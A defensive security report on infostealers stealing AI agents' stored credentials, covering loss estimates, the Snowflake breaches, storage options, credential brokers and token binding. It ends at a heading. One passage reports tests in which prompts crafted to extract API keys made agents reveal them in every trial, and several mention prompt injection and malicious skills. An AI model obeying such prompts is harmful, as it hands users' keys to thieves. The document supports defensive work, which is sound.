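
### Why one more target costs almost nothing

By the time an infostealer is running on a machine, its operator has already paid for the malware, the lure and the server that receives the data. Copying one more folder adds very little to that cost, especially when the operator can remotely update the list of files to steal.

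If an operator's malware reaches a million machines, 1% of them have a particular agent, and 1% of those contain a key that sells for $10, the operator gets 100 keys and earns $1,000. Adding the agent to the malware's list of targets may take only a few minutes, so even $100 would make it worthwhile. It takes more work when a product encrypts its data or stores it in an unusual format, because the developer has to write code to read it.

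An agent therefore doesn't have to be especially valuable to become a target. Adding agents to the malware's target list increases the loss from infections that would have happened anyway, but doesn't by itself make users more likely to be infected. Infection could become more likely if criminals earned enough from agent data to spend more on spreading malware, or on bait aimed at people who use agents.

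### What Carol could lose

The same calculation gives Carol's expected loss if we replace what the thief would earn from each credential with what its misuse would cost her, and leave out C, which she doesn't pay. The table assumes that an infostealer copies her files on Monday and that a buyer tries every credential on Thursday. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Credential | Loss if misused | Chance it works | Expected loss, all exposed | Expected loss, last three kept elsewhere | Expected loss, short-lived tokens (5% chance) |
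|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $2,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Calendar | $100 | 50% | $50 | $50 | $5 |
| Telegram bot | $100 | 80% | $80 | $80 | $5 |
| Code host | $5,000 | 80% | $4,000 | $0 | $250 |
| Cloud account | $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 | $0 | $500 |
| Model provider | $800 | 80% | $640 | $0 | $40 |
| Total | $18,000 | | $13,770 | $1,130 | $900 |

With all six credentials exposed on her laptop, Carol's expected loss is $13,770. Moving the code-host, cloud and model credentials off the laptop cuts the loss by 92%, to $1,130. Moving the other three instead cuts it by only 8%, to $12,640. She therefore needs to know which credentials could do the most damage before she decides which to move.

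Short-lived tokens reduce the loss to $900 because nearly all of them have expired by Thursday. This works only if the thief can't renew them, for example by using Carol's refresh tokens.

The benefit also depends on how slowly thieves act. If half of them acted before the tokens expired, the expected loss would be $9,000, assuming they could do the full damage in that time. Malware that stayed on the laptop could also collect each new token as the agent received it.

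The table leaves out losses to other people. Carol maintains a payment system for a client, and a thief who changed its code could cost that client much more than the $5,000 in the table. Carol's incentive to protect the credential is therefore weaker than it should be.

### What if the keys were already there?

The strongest argument against blaming agents is that an infostealer collects data from all over the machine. Varonis' *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026) describes malware whose seller claims it can gather data from nine browsers, ten password managers, more than 160 cryptocurrency wallets and wallet extensions, and 30 cloud command-line tools into a single archive. If an agent copied a user's cloud key from one folder to another, the thief would have got it either way. The agent adds to the loss only if some credentials are on the machine solely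 because of the agent.

Suppose Carol already had her cloud key and code-host token saved on the laptop before she tried an agent. Those two credentials account for $12,000 of her expected loss, so the agent adds at most $1,770. If her browser was also signed in to her email and calendar, a thief could probably have got into those too. The agent would then add only the $720 for the Telegram bot and the model key, about 5% of her total expected loss.

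Now suppose she used to manage her cloud account through the provider's website, entering a code from her phone each time, and created the access key only so that the agent could work unattended. The agent is then responsible for another $8,000, or $8,720 in all, which is 63% of the total. The laptop contains the same files in both cases, so you can't work out how much of the danger the agent created just by listing what it stores or what a thief took from it.

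Browsers also concentrated credentials long before agents did. The average listing on Genesis Market covered 48 services, compared with Carol's six connections. Nurmi and colleagues found that a typical victim had created about one new password for every three services, so a single stolen password could often open several accounts. AI platform keys are a small share of stolen secrets, about 5% in the data Wiz studied. But that share understates what agents store, because an agent's files can also contain cloud keys and code-host tokens, which such studies count separately.

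Rubín explains that infostealers' collection rules specify folders and file types, and may limit how deeply the malware searches and how large a file it takes. The objection therefore goes too far if it assumes that infostealers copy the entire disk. A key in an oddly named project folder might escape such a search, but the thief is more likely to get it if an agent copies it into its own settings, which are in the same place on every user's machine. An agent can thus increase the loss by making an existing credential easier to find, even if it creates no new ones.

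The argument that agents make a machine more valuable to attack is strongest when someone creates a powerful, long-lasting key for an agent on a machine that had nothing similar. It is much weaker for a developer who already kept many keys on their laptop. Many early users of coding agents were probably such developers, but people who previously had no reason to own an API key or bot token are now getting them for personal agents.

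### Sorting stolen data is becoming cheaper

UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026) argues that ordinary victims used to have some protection because their stolen logs sat among tens of thousands of others, most of which nobody read. RSOC, a University of Texas centre that helps colleges and state agencies with security, gives no figures for how many logs went unread. The notes to *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of Talos Takes, the podcast from Cisco's threat research group Talos, likewise describe finding the worthwhile victims as slow, tedious work.

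Two pieces of malware published in 2026 are meant to do this work automatically. Dolphin X, which Varonis reported in July, offers its customers an "AI Profiler" that scores infected machines by which programs are installed and how the victim uses them. The operator gets a daily summary that lists the most promising victims first. RSOC expects such a ranking to favour computers with a password manager, cloud tools and server keys, which many developers and researchers have on their laptops.

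Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, explains that VOLTA, the infostealer that has language models rank stolen data, also writes a profile of each victim, estimating what their assets are worth and assessing how careful they are about security. It uses the stolen sessions to find out more, for example by confirming a home address from shopping receipts. The model looks for connections between scattered details that a person reading the log might miss. Markovic (2026), in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*, reports that the malware's settings suggest its author sells customised copies. If so, a criminal could use such a system without knowing how to build one.

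Cheaper sorting lowers C in the formula, so logs that were once not worth reading can become profitable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal pays someone $15 an hour to read logs and each takes ten minutes. Reading a log then costs $2.50, so one that would bring in $2 on average isn't worth opening. If a model can do the same job for five cents, that log becomes worth opening.

Carol's $13,770 is her expected loss if someone works through her log. If the chance of that is only one in ten, her expected loss from an infection is $1,377. If automated sorting raised the chance to one in two, her expected loss would be $6,885, even though the malware stole the same data. Sorting wouldn't raise the risk equally for everyone, because a log with little of value might get less attention than before, while Carol's cloud and code-host credentials would move her log towards the top.

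Language models may also make an agent's transcripts more useful to thieves. Few criminals would read months of a stranger's conversations to find one reference to a payment system, but a language model can search all of them at little cost.

There is little evidence yet that these tools have changed what criminals earn. Varonis examined the control panel for Dolphin X but didn't run the malware on an infected computer, so many of the malware's reported features are only the seller's claims. RSOC notes that Dolphin X has no known victims and that its "AI" score could come from fixed rules. *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* (Dutta, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Talos didn't track whether anyone had used VOLTA in real attacks. VOLTA's AI stage is also optional. Neither Varonis nor Fetterman tested how well the rankings predict which victims are worth robbing.

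### The Snowflake breaches

The 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses, show how much damage stolen logins can do even when no AI agent is involved. Late in 2023, criminals learned that many large companies kept huge amounts of customer data in Snowflake accounts protected by little more than a username and password. They then searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins, according to Krebs (2024) in *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions*.

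Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the Snowflake logins came mainly from several infostealers on computers that didn't belong to Snowflake. Cybersecurity Dive reported that some had been stolen as early as November 2020, so they still worked more than three years later. Mandiant saw nothing especially new or sophisticated in the attackers' methods. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), it attributed the scale of the damage to the growing infostealer market and missed chances to protect credentials.

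Connor Moucka, a Canadian who pleaded guilty in August 2026, and his accomplices broke into the accounts of at least 165 Snowflake customers. The US Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports over $2.5 million in ransom payments and over $9.5 million in losses to the companies. The second figure excludes losses to the companies' own customers, who number at least 100 million. The hackers stole call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's customers, and AT&T reportedly paid a hacker $370,000 to delete them.

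The companies' losses were nearly four times what the criminals received in ransoms, and averaged about $58,000 for each of the 165 customers. A log containing one of the logins might have cost around $10. The buyers also had little sorting to do, because they knew which service they wanted and could search for its name.

The Snowflake case is strong evidence that an infostealer infection can lead to a major breach, but weaker evidence that gathering credentials on a laptop makes such a breach more likely. A single stolen login could open a company's whole collection of data. The damage came from the data concentrated in the Snowflake account, and the theft of that login would have been just as dangerous if the infected computer had held no other credentials.

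An agent could recreate those conditions by putting a powerful credential on a machine that didn't have one. For example, a developer who connects a coding agent to a company database may store the database's password in the agent's settings. Snowflake responded to the breaches by requiring stronger passwords and two-factor authentication (Krebs, 2026, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*). Those measures protect ordinary logins but may not protect the keys an agent stores.

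### AI gateways

The clearest examples of credential concentration are on company servers. An AI gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers, can hold the keys for every provider it uses. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives LiteLLM as an example and adds that a gateway may have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal services through MCP. Someone who breaks into the gateway may get access to all of these.

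For 90 days, Wiz ran honeypots (decoy systems meant to attract attackers) that included LiteLLM and other AI software. Some intruders on the LiteLLM decoys searched specifically for the gateway's master key and checked which models it could reach. They, or whoever wrote their tools, evidently knew how LiteLLM works and where its valuable credentials are. Other attackers used the decoys to mine cryptocurrency, which requires only a server's processing power.

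Honeypots show what attackers try to do, and Wiz's findings don't include a loss at a real company. But the findings show that criminals have adapted their tools to target a place where AI credentials collect. An exposed server is also easier to attack than Carol's laptop in one way, because the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into installing anything.

A gateway may nevertheless be safer than keeping keys on every developer's laptop. Suppose 50 developers each keep copies of four providers' keys on their laptops, and each laptop has an independent 2% chance of infection in a year. The chance that at least one set of keys leaks is about 64%. If the company moves the keys to a gateway with a 5% chance of compromise, and the developers delete their copies, that chance falls to about 5%. The gateway becomes a more valuable target, but the company has one machine to defend instead of 50.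 The company loses much of this advantage if the gateway also has broad access to its other systems.

Giving credentials to an agent on a laptop usually doesn't reduce the number of places the user has to defend. The agent keeps its own copies, and the originals stay in the browser, the command-line tools and the project folders.

### Has a stolen agent store led to a larger breach?

There is no well-known public case in which investigators traced a larger breach to files stolen from an agent, although a little-noticed incident report could describe one. None of the incidents described earlier qualifies, because Hudson Rock reported no use of the stolen OpenClaw files, the hijacked Claude accounts led to no known break-in elsewhere, and the theft of METR's key didn't involve an infostealer.

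The lack of a case is not strong evidence that agent data is harmless. Infostealers have targeted it for less than a year, while some of the Snowflake logins were more than three years old when criminals used them. Investigators also may not know which copy of a credential the thief used. If an infostealer took several copies of Carol's cloud key, the cloud provider's records would show only that someone had used the key.

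A clear case would need a key stored only in the agent's files. If Carol created a separate cloud key for her agent and never saved it anywhere else, a login with that key from a stranger's computer would be good evidence that the agent's copy had been stolen. It would also show that using an agent had added to the damage, because Carol would not otherwise have created the key.

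## How much does safer storage on the same machine help?

An agent needs some of its credentials on the user's machine to do its work. The user can keep them in a plaintext file, an environment variable, an encrypted file, the operating system's keychain or a password manager. The safer options can stop an infostealer that only copies files, but they do much less against malware that is running while the agent uses the credentials.

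### Where the secret sits and what unlocks it

A plaintext file is the easiest place to keep keys for an agent that works unattended. Only the user's login protects the file, so the agent can read its keys after a restart without anyone's help. Any other program running under the same account can usually read them too.

An environment variable is little better than a plaintext file if, as often happens, such a file supplies its value at each start. Programs that the agent starts also inherit the variable unless the agent removes it. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample Codex configuration from September 2026, shows that Codex by default passes all its environment variables, including any cloud key, to the commands it runs, even a script that only formats text. Users can turn on a filter that removes variables with "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN" in their names.

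How well encryption protects a file depends on where the key is stored. Cloudflare's Wrangler tool can encrypt its login tokens and put the key in the operating system's keychain, so someone who finds the encrypted file in an old backup can't read it. If a program instead keeps the key in a nearby folder, a thief who copies both the file and the key can read the tokens. Having the user type in a password would avoid this, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to restart unattended.

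A keychain is the operating system's store for secrets, such as Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows or GNOME Keyring on Linux. It encrypts what programs put in it and normally unlocks when the user logs in. In the code that added keychain storage for Codex's MCP logins, OpenAI notes that only Codex can read these entries unless the user grants another program access, whereas any program the user runs can read logins stored in a file.

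*Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), by the security company Netwrix, is less optimistic. It examines the code editor VS Code, which encrypts its extensions' secrets and keeps the encryption key in the keychain. It concludes that this protects the secrets if someone reads the disk while the system is off, but not while the machine is in use, because any program running as the user can get the key. The disagreement comes partly from differences between operating systems. macOS can tie an entry to the program that saved it and ask the user before another program reads it. Windows and most Linux desktops generally give an unlocked secret to any program in the user's session, so OpenAI's description fits a Mac best.

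Keychains also cause trouble for unattended work. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, warns that a remote session without a desktop may have no way to respond to the keychain's password prompt, and suggests using an environment variable instead. OpenAI tells people who run Codex with a ChatGPT login on an automated server to switch from the keychain to a file. An agent therefore tends to lose the keychain's protection when it runs unattended. The coding agent vix, by contrast, won't log in if it can't find a keychain. This is safer, but someone has to set up a working keychain on each server first.

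With a password manager, the agent's settings contain only a reference to the secret. Chainlink's *Managing Secrets with 1Password CLI* describes how 1Password's command-line tool finds the references in a settings file, authenticates with 1Password, fetches the real values and passes them as environment variables to a single command. The variables disappear when the command finishes, which may take only seconds, but an agent that runs all day has the secret the whole time.

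The password manager needs unlocking as well. A person can do this with a password or a fingerprint, but an unattended agent needs an access token to open it. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* tells Bitwarden users to make such a token available to OpenClaw's background service. In a setup guide for OpenClaw and 1Password, the blogger mprokopov saves the token in a plaintext start-up file on the server. A thief who copied that file could probably fetch every secret the token covers. The arrangement still has some advantages over plaintext keys, since the user can limit the token to the agent's own secrets and, after a theft, has to cancel one token instead of six keys.

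### The limit that all of them share

An agent has to hold a secret in usable form at some point, unless a separate credential broker makes the requests. That is why Rubín expects encryption to help little when the key is stored beside the data or when any program running as the user can get the data decrypted.

Malware that Alice starts by mistake runs under her user account, just as her agent does. A store that releases secrets to the agent without asking her therefore has to reliably distinguish the two programs, which desktop operating systems mostly aren't built to do.

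OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* describes this limit. When a user has replaced a model key with a reference, OpenClaw passes an encrypted placeholder between its own components and, where it can, swaps in the real key just before a request leaves the program. This keeps the key out of logs and error messages, which is useful because secrets often end up in transcripts. But the real key is still in the program's memory, and OpenClaw describes references as "not a process-isolation boundary", meaning that they don't isolate the agent from the rest of the machine.

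Skills can access stored credentials even more easily than separate malware can. After the ClawHavoc campaign, the login company Auth0 argued that a malicious skill gets the same access as every other skill, even if the user encrypts the file, changes the keys and uses a secrets manager. Auth0 sells a different way of granting access, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of storage.

By September 2026, OpenClaw had partly addressed this by letting users mark entries in its shared store as protected. By default, it doesn't pass protected values to the commands the agent runs. The agent can ask for a new secret, but the user types it into a separate masked prompt, so it never enters the conversation. Users can also mark an entry as readable by the agent, but OpenClaw warns that the agent can then print, send or save it.

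In the example with figures invented for Carol, the benefit of safer storage depends on what the malware can do. Suppose she moves her bot token, code-host token, cloud key and model key into a password manager and deletes every other copy. Her email and calendar logins stay on disk because OpenClaw's references don't cover refresh tokens. If an infostealer only copies files, and the manager's own token isn't among them, her expected loss falls from $13,770 to $1,050. If the malware can also get whatever the agent has unlocked, her expected loss stays at $13,770.

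If 40% of infections were of the more capable kind, her average loss per infection would be about $6,140, or 55% less than with plaintext storage, but the real share is unknown. Deleting every other copy is also difficult, because GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

### What current products do

OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the values in its shared secret store, so only file permissions protect them. OpenClaw's *Secrets* notes that the store is an ordinary database, not a hardware security module (a device built to keep keys from leaving it). OpenClaw advises people who need stronger protection to use an external vault. They aren't tied to one company's product, since OpenClaw publishes instructions for 1Password, Bitwarden, HashiCorp Vault and the open-source tools pass and sops.

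How Claude Code stores login credentials depends on the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, as of November 2026 it uses the encrypted Keychain on a Mac. If the Keychain is locked, for instance during a remote login, Claude Code saves the credentials in a file that only the owner's account can open. On Linux it always uses such a file, and on Windows it relies on the access controls of the user's profile folder.

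SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* confirms the Linux part. Its author logged in to several MCP servers with Claude Code 2.1.257 and found their access tokens in the file in plain text. SecretSpec is a tool for managing secrets, and the post recommends that Anthropic adopt it, but the finding matches Anthropic's own documentation. The post also notes that OAuth governs how a program obtains and renews a token but lets the program choose where to store it.

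Anthropic offers Claude Code users two ways to avoid an ordinary saved login. They can write a script that fetches a key from a vault when Claude Code needs one. For automated jobs, they can create a token that lasts a year. The token can only make model requests, which limits what a thief could do, but a thief could keep using up the owner's allowance for months.

Codex saves its own login in a file by default, but users can choose the keychain instead. For MCP logins, the default is "auto", which uses the keychain when it is available. A user who never changes the settings may therefore have better protection for the services connected to Codex than for the Codex account.

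Other developer tools vary just as much. IntelFusions reports Wiz's finding that GitHub's command-line tool stores tokens in plaintext only when the system has no keychain, while GitLab's tool does so unless the user asks for the keychain. Netwrix lists GitHub's tool as plaintext without mentioning this condition, so Wiz's account is probably more exact. Docker's agent could previously read secrets from the macOS Keychain, but Docker has removed this feature and now tells users to move those secrets elsewhere. The agent can still fetch secrets from 1Password.

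| Product | Default storage | Safer option | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Unencrypted database | References to a password manager or vault | September 2026 |
| Claude Code | Keychain on macOS, file on Linux and Windows | Script that fetches a key from a vault | November 2026 |
| Codex, own login | File | Keychain | September 2026 |
| Codex, MCP logins | Keychain if available | Keychain only | September 2026 |
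| GitHub command-line tool | Keychain if available | Already the default | September 2026 |
| GitLab command-line tool | Plaintext file | Keychain | September 2026 |
| Wrangler | Plaintext file | Encrypted file with its key in the keychain | June 2026 |

These defaults cover only the credentials that the product itself manages. A Mac user whose Claude login is in the Keychain may still have pasted a database password into an MCP settings file. Netwrix examined 14 AI tools in May 2026 and found this combination in several of them. Cline, for example, kept its API keys in VS Code's encrypted storage but its MCP settings in plain text. Netwrix also cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommended plaintext storage. As long as setup guides recommend this, better storage in the agent won't protect every credential the agent uses.

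### The precedent of Chrome

Google has already tried to solve the same problem for Chrome's cookies. On Windows, Chrome used to rely on encryption that the system would decrypt for any program running as the user. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which was meant to let only Chrome decrypt the data. According to Okta, infostealer developers quickly found workarounds.

The free logs that Okta studied date from two years later and still contained thousands of unexpired Google session tokens. Okta doesn't break these down by browser or operating system, and some may have come from machines where App-Bound Encryption wasn't in use, so we can't tell from the number how often the encryption failed. The number does show that theft of browser sessions continued on a large scale.

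App-Bound Encryption may still have been worth building. It forced malware developers to do extra work, and a program that tampers with Chrome's protection gives antivirus software more to detect than one that copies a file. But developers rent infostealers to customers, and once a developer has a workaround, every customer can get it in the next update. A defence for a product as popular as Chrome may therefore not last long.

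An agent with few users might stay protected for longer, because attackers would have less to gain from breaking its defenses. It would lose that advantage as it became popular. Agents are also harder to protect this way than browsers, because an agent regularly passes credentials to skills, scripts and MCP servers that other people wrote, while Chrome can keep its cookies within the browser. Google has since turned to device binding, which aims to make a stolen cookie useless on another machine.

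### Storing less

Malware can't steal a transcript that no longer exists, no matter what it can unlock. Rubín considers keeping less data and limiting each credential's permissions and lifetime just as important as encrypting the file.

Codex saves its full history by default, but users can turn this off or set a maximum size, beyond which it drops the oldest entries. With a shorter history, users can't return to some old conversations, and a personal agent without a memory is much less useful. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the transcripts of finished projects and keep a short memory file that the user reviews now and then.

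Rubín also advises against pasting passwords, keys or customer data into a conversation. Anyone who has pasted a secret while troubleshooting should replace it and then delete the conversation, since deletion won't remove the secret from a backup or a log that has already been stolen. Users can also stop the agent from finding secrets on its own. Codex, for example, has a setting that blocks it from reading chosen files, which keeps their contents out of its transcripts.

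Old connections are perhaps the easiest to cut. If Carol finished the project that needed her cloud account and cancelled the key, her expected loss would fall by $8,000, or 58%, even against malware that can read everything the agent has unlocked. She would have to cancel the key with the cloud provider, because removing it from the agent's settings would leave any stolen copy working.

Users can't easily do this if they don't know what is connected, so Rubín asks agent makers to show each connection, what it can access and when the agent last used it. He also wants them to keep login data separate from ordinary history, so users can delete or share one without affecting the other.

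### The options compared

The table treats malware or a thief that gets only files separately from malware that is active while the agent runs. The ratings are based on how each option works, not on tests against real infostealers.

| Option | What unlocks the secret | If someone copies files at rest | If malware is active while the agent runs | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext file | The user's login | No protection | No protection | Easy |
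| Environment variable | Nothing further once the program has it | Good only if no file supplies the value | Little protection, and child programs may inherit it | Easy, but something must supply the value at each start |
| Encrypted file, key beside it | The key in the nearby file | Little protection | Little protection | Easy |
| Encrypted file, key in the keychain | The keychain | Good | Limited, depending on the operating system | Needs an unlocked keychain |
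| Keychain | Usually the user's login, sometimes with a prompt | Good | Limited, best where the system checks which program is asking | May fail without a desktop session |
| Password manager | The user, or an access token | Good, unless the token is in a readable file | Limited for any secret the agent has fetched | Needs a stored access token |
| Secret cancelled and removed | Nothing | Full | Full | The agent loses that connection |

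## Can an agent work without holding reusable credentials?

An agent can work with many services without holding reusable credentials. A separate program can hold the keys and make requests for the agent, or the agent can use tokens that expire within an hour or work on only one device. The user can also move the agent to another machine. It still has credentials there, but malware on the user's laptop can't read the agent's files.

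Developers designed many of these measures to counter prompt injection. An infostealer reads files directly, so hiding a key from the agent helps only if the malware can't reach the key either. Malware still running on the infected machine may be able to use the agent's access without stealing a key.

### A request through a credential broker

A credential broker holds an agent's secrets and adds them to each request after the agent sends it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the broker runs beside it in a separate container. To use Claude, an agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer. It also limits how many requests the agent can send, how large they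 can be and where they can go.

Before the company's agents had a broker, an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's start-up file, and any program on another agent's machine could read the settings file that held all of that agent's credentials. These findings gave the company good reason to want a broker, but they aren't evidence of how well it works.

A broker that simply forwards requests still lets the agent do anything the key allows at that service. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, present a prototype with tighter limits. Suppose Carol's agent wants to send a question to a model provider. With CapSeal, the request would go through six stages:

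1. The agent opens a session with the broker, which uses the operating system to identify the program that is calling.
2. The agent asks for permission to do one kind of thing, such as sending chat requests to one address at the provider.
3. The broker checks its policy and allows the action, refuses it or asks for extra approval.
4. If the broker allows it, the agent receives a temporary handle, which it sends back with its question.
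5. The broker checks the handle, the destination and the format of the question, then adds the key and makes the request itself.
6. The broker records what happened in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

The handle expires, has a limited number of uses and works only in the session the broker issued it for. A copy would therefore be useless on a thief's computer. The key itself is still an ordinary bearer credential, and the broker has to store it.

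### Can an infostealer reach the broker?

Maiti's broker runs on company servers, where the server-management software holds the secrets and controls who can read them. On a personal computer, the broker may run as an ordinary program under the user's own account.

NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) recommends NemoClaw, its software for running agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, and software outside the sandbox adds the real key, so a hostile instruction to the agent can't get the key out of the sandbox. But NVIDIA also documents that NemoClaw stores the credentials in the user's home folder on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, where an infostealer may find them.

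OpenClaw can also act as a broker, using the encrypted placeholders described in the previous section. It replaces a placeholder with the real credential only for the service that credential belongs to, and refuses placeholders it doesn't recognise. The project warns that this doesn't protect other private data or stop misuse of a permitted service, and that a service can expose the credential to the agent by repeating it in a reply. The real credentials are stored in the unencrypted database described earlier, so an infostealer that can read that file can steal them directly.

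CapSeal has a similar gap. Its design assumes an attacker who can influence the agent's prompts and tools or control outside services, but not one with administrator rights. It relies on the operating system to isolate local programs from each other. The prototype encrypts its stored secrets, but Jin and colleagues didn't test it against malware that runs as the user.

Brokers are much more useful against infostealers when they run under a different user account or on another machine. A thief who copies the agent's files then gets only placeholders or handles. Malware that stays on the machine may still be able to send requests to the broker as if it were the agent. The damage then depends on what the broker allows. If Carol's broker permits only model requests up to $50 a month, the malware can waste that money but can't open her code repositories.

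### Tests of two brokers

The CapSeal paper includes results from testing its prototype, although the abstract mentions only a plan for evaluation. One test used prompts designed to make an agent reveal an API key. The agent revealed the key in every trial under two setups that gave it the key directly, but never did so with CapSeal. The reported margins of error imply about 100 trials of each kind.

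The other security tests are less informative because none of the setups revealed an SSH key or completed an unauthorised request, so CapSeal had nothing to improve on. The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. According to Maiti, a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic AI (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). An agent's code runs in a sandbox on Corvic's platform and chooses a connection by name. The vault then adds the credential to the request.

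The team ran two experiments, one connecting to FRED, a US economic database, and the other to GitHub. Together they included 16 checks, and the team set the expected result for each in advance. The code in the sandbox successfully made a GitHub request that required a login, even though it held no credential. This matters because a sandbox with no working connection would also have leaked nothing.

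The researchers then looked for the credentials where they shouldn't be. They searched the sandbox's environment variables and 12 common storage locations, sent requests to three websites that echo whatever they receive, and contacted two unrelated services. They found no credentials, and all 16 checks gave the expected result.

The FRED connection didn't work, however, because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't get FRED's data. The score of 16 out of 16 doesn't reflect this failure because the only check in the category for working connections was the GitHub request.

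The product's makers chose the sixteen checks and ran them on their own platform, so the results can show that the basic design works, but not how often it would fail. The team didn't test redirected requests or the theft of refresh tokens, or verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials and isolates customers from one another. For infostealers, these gaps matter more than the sandbox does, because a thief who finds no keys in the agent's files could still use a stolen vault login if the vault accepts it from another machine.

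Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for replay of a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the small drop in the last one is easy to accept, because a token that can delete a repository can still do so when a vault holds it.

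### What a broker costs

Someone has to set up the broker and keep it working. Maiti's system also restricts each agent to an approved list of outside services. The company has to keep the list current as the services' network addresses change, and make exceptions when developers try something new. CapSeal requires changes to some existing SSH workflows, because it runs remote commands itself instead of letting the agent use the user's SSH login.

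A broker also may not support every service the user needs or protect every important key. Docker limits each of its agent sandboxes to certain credentials, so a Codex sandbox can't use an Anthropic key. Its built-in list of model providers also leaves out OpenRouter. NVIDIA's OpenShell, the software underneath NemoClaw, keeps model keys out of the sandbox but supplies some other credentials as environment variables.

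The broker is also a new place where credentials are concentrated, like the company gateways discussed earlier. Some brokers can read the agent's traffic too. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the broker for the company's Hermes Agent decrypts everything the sandbox sends so that it can swap in the real keys. Anyone who took over that broker could presumably read the agent's private requests as well as use its keys.

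Hosted services have the same problem on a larger scale. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored with applications on its platform. Its disclosure doesn't establish that anyone took or used all of them, but every affected customer had to treat their secrets as exposed, and Hugging Face advised them to replace their credentials.

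### Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions

OAuth can limit the damage from a stolen token in two ways. When Carol connects her agent to a calendar, the agent requests particular permissions, called scopes, and the service shows them to her for approval. If she approves only reading events, a thief with the access token can't change her calendar or read her email. The token also expires. If it lasts an hour and malware copies it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average.

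A stolen refresh token can undo the time limit. Most of the JSON web tokens in the logs Okta studied were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, but malware can also steal the refresh tokens that renew them, even when a website hides the refresh tokens from code running on its pages. Renewing a token doesn't give it more access than Carol approved, so a thief with a read-only calendar connection can keep reading her calendar but still can't change it.

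Some services issue a new refresh token at every renewal and cancel the old one. If the thief and Carol's agent both use the same token, the service can recognise the second attempt as reuse and end the connection. This works well for an agent that renews its access every hour, but less well for one that Carol stopped using last month, because the thief may then be the only one renewing the token.

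A safer arrangement keeps the refresh token on another machine and gives the agent only access tokens. Malware that copied the agent's files would then have access for an hour at most, though if it stayed on the machine it could still collect new tokens. Okta recommends keeping refresh tokens in a keychain or password manager, which is easier to set up but has the limits described in the previous section.

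Where a service offers only API keys, users can still restrict them. Okta notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let users cap spending on a key, and that some keys can be limited to approved network addresses. In the invented example, a $50 cap on Carol's model key would cut her expected loss on that key from $640 to $40. An address limit would stop someone who bought the stolen key from using it on another network, but it would not stop malware from sending requests from her laptop.

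Narrow permissions also limit what an agent can do. An agent that can only read a calendar can't move a meeting, so Carol would have to approve more access or move it herself. Separate connections make mistakes easier to undo because, as Auth0 points out, a user can cancel access to GitHub without breaking the calendar connection. But some products combine permissions that users might prefer to keep separate. With GitHub Copilot in a Docker sandbox, the token that runs the agent also gives access to the user's repositories.

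### Proof of possession and device binding

A service can also make a token useless without a matching private key. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and gives the service the public one. When the agent uses the token, it signs the request with the private key, and the service checks the signature. This is called proof of possession, and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) adds it to OAuth tokens.

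Proof of possession alone doesn't stop an infostealer that can also copy the private key, as the malware did in the OpenClaw theft of February 2026.

Device binding ties a token to a private key kept in hardware that can sign with the key but won't release it. On most recent Windows computers this hardware is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on Macs it is the Secure Enclave. A thief who copies every file on the disk still can't use the token on another machine.

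Google developed Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to protect browser logins this way. When a user signs in to a supporting website, Chrome creates a key pair in the hardware and sends the site the public key. The site issues a cookie that expires quickly, and Chrome can get a new one only by proving that it still has the private key. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to follow a person from one site to another.

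Ackerman and colleagues, who work on DBSC at Google, argue that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. DBSC instead makes cookies expire soon enough that a stolen one is of little use. They report that Google has seen a "significant reduction" in theft of the sessions that DBSC protects, but they don't give a number.

A stolen cookie works until it expires, so the protection has a short gap. Malware that stays on the computer can also act through the user's own browser or wait for logins to sites that don't use DBSC. Still, most infostealer customers buy a log and try it later on their own machines, and a device-bound session should have expired by then.

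### Who supports device binding?

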